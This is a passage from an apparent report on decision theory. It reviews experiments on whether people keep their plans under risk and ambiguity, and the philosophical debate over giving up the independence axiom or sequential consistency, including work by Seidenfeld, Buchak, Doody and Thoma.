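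The psychologists Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer compared people's plans with their later choices by offering them the same gamble twice. Before the first gamble, people planned whether they would take the second if they won the first, and whether they would take it if they lost. After the first gamble, they chose again. People who had won tended to be more cautious than they had planned, and people who had lost tended to be more willing to gamble.

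These people are dynamically inconsistent but may still satisfy consequentialism, because a win or loss that actually happened is part of the history. Someone may reasonably be more cautious with money they have just won. If they made a mistake, it was failing to foresee this when they planned. Busemeyer, Barkan and colleagues tested consequentialism alongside other principles in 2000 and, according to Cubitt and colleagues, found more evidence against the others.

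### Naive, sophisticated and resolute people

A single choice rarely reveals what kind of chooser someone is. Naive and sophisticated players, for example, both take the 3,000 after surviving, but the naive player expects to gamble and so values the game more highly beforehand. An experimenter can tell them apart by also asking what the game is worth to them.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used both choices and valuations to classify people. They found that most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This counts against consistent planning as a description of behaviour, because consistent planning assumes foresight that few of these people showed.

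Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, reached a different result with a simpler task, in which people divided a sum of money twice, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a sizeable minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic (myopic people ignored the second decision when making the first). The difference in tasks may explain the difference in proportions. If so, the labels are better descriptions of how people approach a particular problem than of lasting differences between people.

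### Bets with unknown odds

People who dislike unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, also face the conflict between dynamic consistency and consequentialism. In a study with 157 participants in Rotterdam, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested which of the two principles such people give up (*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, 2020).

In one experiment, a bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The 100 even cards had the same mix of colours. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10. A bet on red both times wins with 66 of the 200 cards. A bet on blue for odd cards and yellow for even cards wins with 67, however many are blue, because fewer blue cards means more yellow ones. People who dislike unknown odds should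 therefore prefer this mixed bet.

They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. If it was odd, only the bet on blue still mattered, and nobody knew how many of the 100 odd cards were blue. A person who dislikes unknown odds and considers only what can still happen should now switch to red, while someone who sticks to their plan should stay with blue.

Fifty-one people showed an aversion to unknown odds in separate questions about another bag. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The difference is clearer among the 22 who had chosen a mixed bet beforehand, of whom 17 switched to red and only four kept to their plan. In an earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, where people only imagined receiving the news, 73% of all participants satisfied consequentialism, the same share as in Rotterdam.

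Nineteen of the 51 seem to have satisfied both principles, which should be impossible for someone who is averse to unknown odds and always prefers the higher of two known chances of winning. Eighteen of them had bet on red both times, giving up one winning card in 200, worth five cents on average. Bleichrodt and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut by people who didn't work out the mixed bet. But a cautious person who valued bets in stages would also choose red, because once they know whether the card is odd, red has a 33% chance of winning, while blue might have only a 1% chance. They would plan on red from the start and never change their mind. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since both involve the same five-cent loss.

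The test of consequentialism also has a weakness. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the choice after the news with a choice about a different bag, filled by someone else, so people might have chosen differently because they believed different things about the two bags. Participants also didn't know they would choose again, so we can't tell from their first bets whether they would have foreseen the change.

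Other researchers have tried to sort people into types when odds are unknown. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects, for more than half of participants, expected utility theory's assumption that people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Caferra, Hey and colleagues had people divide money twice, some groups for real money and others not. Many participants avoided dynamic inconsistency by being resolute or sophisticated, or by following expected utility.

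### Dividing lottery tickets between two families

The mother who honours a coin toss shows how someone might care about fair chances and still keep to a plan. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, found that most people in a similar position do not keep to their plan. Their 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, each divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, after a computer had already given the families another ten, often unequally. The family holding the one winning ticket among the 20 would receive a real donation of $10.

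Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A participant who wants equal chances gives two to A and eight to B, so that each family has ten. Most did this when they chose before the draw. If the participant then learns that the winning ticket is one of the ten they gave out, the computer's tickets can no longer win, and B has an 80% chance. Participants then got an unexpected opportunity to revise their division, and most changed it to five tickets each.

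Across the four main groups, the most common pattern by far, with 44% of the pairs of choices, was to equalise the families' overall chances beforehand and then split the remaining tickets equally after the news. People equalised the overall chances and kept to that division, as the mother does, in only 17% of the pairs.

The revision makes a fair division unfair. If the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A, a fair-minded participant gives the other ten to B. But if the participant then splits them equally whenever one of those tickets wins, A has a 50% chance through the computer's tickets and another 25% through the participant's. The families end up with chances of 75% and 25%, just as Abigail and Benjamin would have unequal chances if their mother tossed again only after heads.

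People did not seem to choose carelessly. Participants who had already decided both before and after a draw still revised more than half of their choices. In another group, the experimenters offered to add ten cents to the donation if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused in 75% of cases, and still refused in 47% when the offer was $5.

#### Changing preferences or following a rule

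Andreoni and colleagues considered two main explanations. One is that people care about each family's chances, but judge them from the present. They want equal overall chances before the draw and equal remaining chances after it, so their preferences change with the news. The other is that people follow a rule of treating the families equally whenever they act, without judging the rule by the overall chances it produces. Andreoni and colleagues call this a rejection of consequentialism, by which they mean judging an action only by its consequences, a sense closer to the ethical doctrine. In the sense used elsewhere in this report, people who split the tickets equally after the news are consequentialists, because they ignore tickets that can no longer win.

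To separate the explanations, the experimenters let some participants give up the chance to revise, and asked others to write instructions in advance. A resolute participant is included for comparison:

| Kind of participant | Offered a way to rule out revision | Asked in advance what to do if one of their tickets wins |
|---|---|---|
| Has changing preferences and foresees it | Accepts | Keeps the original division |
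| Follows a rule of equal treatment | Refuses | Splits the tickets equally |
| Resolute about equal overall chances | Doesn't mind | Keeps the original division |

The 72 participants who could rule out revision preferred to do so in 41% of cases, preferred to stay flexible in 30%, and did not mind in 29%. Those who had switched from equal overall chances to an equal split at both earlier opportunities most needed protection from their later choices, yet they asked for commitment only 17% of the time and for flexibility more than half the time. Those who had never revised asked for commitment more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. The 41% figure therefore seems weaker evidence for changing preferences than it would be on its own. When people chose to stay flexible, they revised 85% of their divisions.

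The written instructions are stronger evidence for a rule. Of the instructions given by 46 participants, 57% called for an equal split and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. When people in one of the main groups revised after the news, the figures were 53% and 15%. Participants therefore planned to do what others did, so people changing their minds on hearing the news can't explain most of the switching.

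The conflict exists before the draw. Giving two tickets to A and eight to B determines who wins if one of those ten comes up. An instruction to split the ten equally in that case contradicts the division, although the person makes both decisions with the same information. This is closer to Kahneman and Tversky's result than to the change of mind in the $100 and $110 example. People give incompatible answers to a question about the whole lottery and a question about one stage of it.

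Participants' explanations fit this interpretation. Almost everyone who switched said they had been trying to equalise the chances both times, and one wrote, "I used the same logic as I did before." Nobody mentioned a conflict. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that following a rule is the most common attitude, although some participants' preferences do seem to change.

These results don't show whether people would defend the rule after seeing that it gives the families unequal overall chances. People might regard each decision as a separate duty to be fair, or they might have failed to combine the stages. Participants' instructions matched their later choices, which suggests that they understood what they were planning for. A version in which people divided money instead of tickets required less arithmetic and produced similar behaviour. However, unexpectedly asking people to confirm or revise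 a decision may itself encourage some of them to change it.

Unlike these participants, the mother may also have reasons to honour a toss. Abigail and Benjamin take part in the toss and can hold her to the result, whereas the Kenyan families took no part in the draw. The experiment shows that people often abandon equal overall chances when nobody has a claim to the result, but not how they would treat someone who had won fairly.

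### Using the evidence to decide what people should do

These experiments can show which principle people break, but not which one they ought to follow. Seventeen of the 22 people with mixed bets in Rotterdam switched to red after the news. All 17 switches were mistakes if people should carry out their plans, but not if people should ignore what can no longer happen, in which case the original bet may have been the mistake.

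What people do bears on what they should do only if we add a further premise. One possible premise is that a preference deserves more respect if people keep it after they understand the conflict it creates. Savage changed his answers to Allais's questions when he noticed such a conflict. The participants in San Diego had experience with their own revisions, but none of them mentioned the unequal overall chances, so it is unclear whether they passed this test. An experimenter could show them the 75% and 25% and ask whether they still wanted to revise.

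Another possible premise is that people ought to do something only if they can. This would count against resolute choice if people could not carry out plans they no longer found attractive, but Hey and Panaccione classified most of their participants as resolute. The premise therefore gives no general reason to reject resolute choice, though some people may find it harder than others.

A third premise is that if a principle is hard to reject, people should rarely violate it. With this premise, the experiments would give some support to Bowling and colleagues' claim about sequential consistency, but only if the axiom means that people should ignore risks that are over. In Nottingham, 55% of participants violated independence in the usual direction, while the experimenters found no sign that escaped risks affected choices. If the axiom means that people should do what they planned, the evidence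 is much less favourable, because people broke their plans in several of these experiments.

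## Which axiom is cheaper to give up

Bowling and colleagues think that someone might reject independence but would find it much harder to reject sequential consistency. Logic partly supports this view, since anyone who rejects sequential consistency also rejects independence, whereas the staged player rejects independence but keeps sequential consistency. Giving up independence alone is therefore the smaller departure from expected utility. But it may still be harder to accept, because giving up one assumption can force a person to give up another.

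### What has to go with independence

Suppose someone has a complete and transitive ranking, rejects independence, and keeps sequential consistency. They must then care about a preliminary coin flip, so they have to give up reduction. Giving up memorylessness would be easier, but it isn't enough.

Someone who would rather keep reduction must give up sequential consistency instead. Both options also mean giving up independence. Neither pair of axioms includes the other, so logic can't determine which loss is smaller.

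Etchart-Vincent is fairly favourable to giving up reduction, because people often violate it anyway and those who do can avoid the usual charges of irrationality. She emphasises that giving it up makes probabilities in decision trees awkward to calculate, which may be why few theorists have pursued the idea. Her view seems too generous, given that the staged player would pay up to 170 to hear nothing until the end of the game and may prefer a smaller prize with the same chance of winning.

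The philosopher Isaac Levi instead proposed keeping both axioms but not requiring people to be able to rank every pair of options.

| View | Keeps | Gives up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Both axioms, reduction, a complete ranking | The popular answers in the 3,000 and 4,000 game | Treating reasonable preferences as mistakes |
| Staged evaluation | Sequential consistency, a complete ranking | Independence, reduction | Paying more for the same chances when they come in different stages |
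| Resolute choice, including Machina's version | Reduction, the original plan | Both axioms | Letting escaped risks affect choices, with no rule for how far back to look |
| Consistent planning | Reduction, acting on present preferences | Both axioms | Paying to remove options or avoid news |
| Limits on average cost | Reduction | Both axioms, continuity | Recklessness on one branch because another would have been safe |
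| Levi's proposal | Both axioms, reduction | A complete ranking | Arbitrary choices that add up to a loss |

### Seidenfeld's argument

Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) started a debate about which axiom to weaken. Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive, and Levi's proposal weakens completeness. As the journal's *Editors' Note* summarises the argument, giving up independence makes a series of choices incoherent in a way that Levi's proposal does not. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld similarly regard independence as necessary for avoiding a kind of sure loss in a series of choices.

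In outline, Levi allows a person to have several scales of value at once. In the 3,000 and 4,000 game, for example, someone might be unable to say whether 3,000 is worth 70% or 90% as much to them as 4,000. The gamble is better at 70% and the sure 3,000 is better at 90%, both beforehand and after surviving. If an option is acceptable whenever it is best on at least one scale, this person may plan to gamble and then take the 3,000 without violating independence. But neither choice expresses a preference, so the proposal doesn't help anyone who definitely prefers the 3,000 once it is certain.

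Such a person could also swap a sure 3,000 for the gamble, and then the gamble for a sure 2,990. Each swap is acceptable to them, but the two together leave them 10 worse off. They can avoid this loss by remembering what they gave up, which sequential consistency allows because the first swap really happened.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, explains Seidenfeld's objection with a variant of Seidenfeld's example. In the 3,000 and 4,000 game, the player would be offered two tickets. One is free and lets a survivor choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The other costs 10 and lets a survivor choose between the 80% chance of 4,000 and nothing.

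A sophisticated player with the popular preferences knows that they would take the 3,000 if they held the free ticket, which makes that ticket worth 870 at the start. They also know that they would gamble with the paid ticket, which makes it worth about 1,030 after the fee, so they pay for it.

They will certainly regret this at some point. If the game ends at once, they have paid the fee of 10 for nothing. If it continues, they could have had the same gamble without the fee, or a sure 3,000. Rabinowicz finds this embarrassing but perhaps bearable, because the regret may not last. If the gamble succeeds, they end up with 3,990, while with the free ticket they would have taken the 3,000.

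Seidenfeld objects instead that the player violates dynamic substitution, the principle that a plan remains acceptable when we replace one of its later options with another that is equally good at that point. Suppose we replace the gamble on the paid ticket with a sure 2,440, which a survivor would find equally good. The paid ticket is then worth only about 700 at the start, so the player chooses the free one.

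McClennen, who would give up independence and keep ordering, objected in *Ordering and Independence* (1988) that dynamic substitution is too similar to independence to support it. The objection is fair because, for someone who accepts reduction, replacing an option in a plan is the same as replacing part of a gamble, and independence already implies that replacing one part with an equally good one makes no difference.

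Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, opposed weakening either axiom. His assumptions about decision trees that lead to independence also rule out cyclic choices, so they give no reason to keep independence while weakening the transitivity part of ordering.

A person who has a complete ranking and satisfies sequential consistency also satisfies dynamic substitution, because two continuations that are equally good after a history must also make equally good plans. The staged player, for example, values the paid ticket at about 700 with either prize and chooses the free ticket both times. Seidenfeld's objection applies only to people who give up sequential consistency along with independence, which is some support for Bowling and colleagues' view that sequential consistency is the axiom to keep.

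### Ties between later options

To answer McClennen, Seidenfeld tried to derive dynamic substitution from assumptions that a sophisticated player already accepts. The player works backwards from the last choice, chooses among the plans they can carry out using a single ranking, and has the same preferences throughout. The proof relies on cases where two later options are equally good.

Suppose a survivor with the paid ticket can choose between the gamble and a sure 2,440. The player will be indifferent between the two when the time comes, but the ticket's value at the start depends on which one they expect to choose.

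| What the player expects to do | Value of the paid ticket at the start |
|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,030 |
| Either, with equal probability | 950 |
| Take the 2,440 | 700 |

Rabinowicz considers three ways of handling such ties. The player might count on following the plan as long as nothing better comes up, treat their later choice as random, or use a looser standard for judging which plans they can carry out. Rabinowicz argues that the proof is invalid if the player counts on the plan or treats the choice as random. With the looser standard, someone who violates independence has no reason to accept that a single ranking should decide among the plans.

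Seidenfeld replied that Rabinowicz had neglected the assumption of stable preferences, and Rabinowicz (2000) tried to clarify what stability means. Seidenfeld (2000) responded in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts* with two gambles that are both acceptable in the same series of choices, even though the person strictly prefers one of them. The same tension arises in the paid ticket with a tie, where a survivor may choose either option even though the plans are worth 1,030 and 700 at the start.

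Katie Steele argues in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* that Seidenfeld's argument depends on how people should model their own future ties. She finds it much more persuasive than its critics had assumed, though she considers ways to resist it. The table supports her. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need to predict how they will break a tie, because every tied option contributes the same expected utility to the plan. A sophisticated player does need to predict this, but has no reason to follow the prediction when the time comes.

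### Doody's coin flip

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is the most developed recent defence of rejecting independence, and it has a similar difficulty with ties. Buchak orders the possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ from worst to best. The value of a gamble is the utility of the worst outcome plus a weighted amount for each improvement on it:

u(x₁) + Σ r(pⱼ) × (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)),

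where the sum runs from the second-worst outcome to the best, and pⱼ is the chance of getting xⱼ or better. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, so the person is cautious even if each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, describes a person with r(p) = p² who can bet on a horse with a 25% chance of winning. In dollars, the bets are:

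| Option | Average payout | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| $4 if the horse wins, $2 if it loses | 2.50 | 2.125 |
| $1 if the horse wins, $3 if it loses | 2.50 | 2.125 |
| A fair coin decides between the two bets | 2.50 | 2.031 |

This person finds the two bets equally good but doesn't want to let a coin decide between them. Doody finds this odd, since letting the coin decide doesn't seem any riskier. The two bets and the coin flip between them all have the same variance.

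The problem gets worse if the person has to predict how they will break a tie. Behind one door are tickets for the two bets and a sure $2.125, and they may take any one of the three. Behind another door is a sure $2.0625. The person prefers each prize behind the first door to the $2.0625. But if they expect to pick among the three at random, the first door is worth only $2 to them, so they open the second.

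They might instead go through the prizes in some order. If they first decide whether to take or eliminate one prize, they will take it, whichever it is, because eliminating it would leave a less valuable tie between the other two. The first door is then worth $2.125. If they compare two prizes and then compare the winner with the third, the first door is worth either $2.078 or $2.031, depending on the order. Which door they should choose therefore depends on how they expect to deliberate about prizes they consider equally good.

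Doody rejects the reply that these are different decision problems, arguing that they are different ways of thinking about the same prizes. Another reply is that sometimes there may be no fact about which door a rational person should open. But then people would often get no advice from the theory, because such cases can arise whenever a person finds risky options equally good.

The coin flip is a problem for only some people who reject independence. A staged player values each bet at $2.125, so a coin that decides between them is also worth $2.125. Someone who satisfies betweenness doesn't mind tossing the coin either, since the two bets are equally good. But betweenness doesn't protect them from Seidenfeld's objection, which involves mixing each option with a third outcome. Staged evaluation avoids both problems, so keeping sequential consistency has a practical benefit as well as some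 intuitive appeal.

Buchak's defenders could respond to Doody with resolute choice. The person would adopt one of the equally good plans and carry it out, so they wouldn't need to predict a random choice. But as Doody notes, *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* shows that this reply has a serious drawback.

*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) starts with a conversation in which the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Both answers seem sensible, since the series makes $5,000 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of losing money. Samuelson showed that an expected utility maximiser can't give both answers if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series.

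Buchak's theory allows both answers. With r(p) = p² and a constant value for each dollar, one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, while any series of three or more has a positive value. But suppose the colleague expects a hundred such offers during his life. If he plans for all of them together and sticks to the plan, he will accept every one, and the caution the theory was supposed to justify disappears. He can keep his caution by considering each bet separately, but then the theory's advice depends on how he happens to group his bets. This argument is strong for small, repeated bets but weaker for a single choice with very large stakes.

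### Risk attitudes as ends or means

What the player wants partly determines whether paying a dealer for nothing is irrational. Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that a preference for some kinds of gambles may be one of a person's ends, or only a way of pursuing other ends. She concludes that arguments from sure losses can't establish independence in either case.

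If gambles are ends in themselves, a person may get what they want even while losing money. But this view also permits choices that violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives a better result whatever happens. Even most critics of expected utility accept this principle. For example, someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a sure 90 to a coin toss between 100 and 110. Someone tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some sweets might also turn down a free extra sweet that only one of them could win, because it would make their chances unequal.

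If outcomes are the only ends, the player can avoid paying for a commitment by turning down the 3,000 even though they lean towards it, so they don't need to adopt independence. Buchak also treats only outcomes as ends. People with the same goals may pursue them more prudently or more adventurously, as long as they respect dominance.

Thoma's conclusion also matters for sequential consistency, which, like independence, restricts attitudes to gambles. If such attitudes are ends, it is unclear why they must satisfy either axiom. If they are means, and reason allows a range of them, anyone who wants to impose sequential consistency has to explain why it should limit that range.

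People who regard gambles as ends can test their view on the sure 90. If choosing it seems plainly mistaken to them, they already let outcomes limit what they may want from a gamble. Defenders of expected utility have to explain why someone who wants only money, and has settled how much each sum is worth, has only one right choice between a safe amount and a moderately favourable bet. If they can't, they should allow more than one attitude to risk. Someone who accepts Buchak's view should worry more about the hundred bets, because there the cautious policy almost certainly leaves them with less of what they want.

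### The present preference or the plan

Thoma argues that Hammond's case for independence requires the player both to choose the best gamble still available and to end up with the gamble that was best at the start. Each requirement makes sense on some view of what the player wants, but Thoma finds no single view that supports both. If the player cares about both gambles, they need to compromise, but this doesn't mean they should change their preferences to remove the conflict.

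Seidenfeld defends the sophisticated player by arguing that the better plan was never available. Thoma replies that it is unavailable only because the player insists on acting on present preferences, and that this insistence needs its own justification. This is a good reply if the player cares only about outcomes. It is weaker if the player wants certainty for its own sake, because gambling then means giving up something they value. Thoma also cites R. A. Briggs's 2015 paper on the drawbacks of abandoning a close relative of independence as tentative support for the argument from later choices. Philosophers still disagree about how much this conflict shows.

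A defender of present preferences should reconsider if people can easily carry out such plans and are glad afterwards that they did, even when the gamble fails. The better plan would then be available. An experiment could also produce evidence against the plan. The experimenter could let people plan, show survivors both comparisons side by side, and ask which choice they endorse. If nearly everyone who had planned to gamble endorsed taking the 3,000, it would be hard to maintain that the risk they had escaped was still part of what they wanted. The survivors in Nottingham rarely mentioned the past, but nobody had asked them to make a plan.

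### How finely to describe outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can avoid many of these conflicts by describing outcomes in more detail. Thoma cites Richard Pettigrew's 2015 reply to Buchak as an example of the extreme version, in which an outcome includes the whole gamble that produced it. Buchak objects to describing outcomes in this much detail, and Thoma adds that doing so helps expected utility only if there is already a good reason to accept independence. The approach protects sequential consistency in the same way, so it can't show that one axiom is easier to give up than the other.

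Bradley and Stefánsson explain the mother's concern for fairness by placing value on the chances themselves, which avoids building everything into the outcomes. But Thoma worries that if chances have their own value, nothing guarantees that a higher chance of something good is better than a lower one. Someone might prefer a 50% chance of a treat to a 60% chance, and dominance would again be at risk. The mother's defenders can answer that fairness gives her a specific reason to care about equal chances, but they still need to say which reasons of this kind count.

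A rule for describing outcomes is more convincing if someone states it before looking at the choices it has to explain. One possible rule is to include a past risk only if the person would care if it turned out to be fake. The mother would care a great deal if the coin turned out to have two heads, because Benjamin would never have had a chance. The same test applies to a player who survives the first stage of the game and then learns from the host that the 75% risk was never real and everybody reaches the choice. If the player would switch from the gamble to the sure 3,000, the escaped risk mattered to them, as Machina says it can. If they would choose as before, the risk was not part of the outcome for them, and they have no reason to let it affect their choice.
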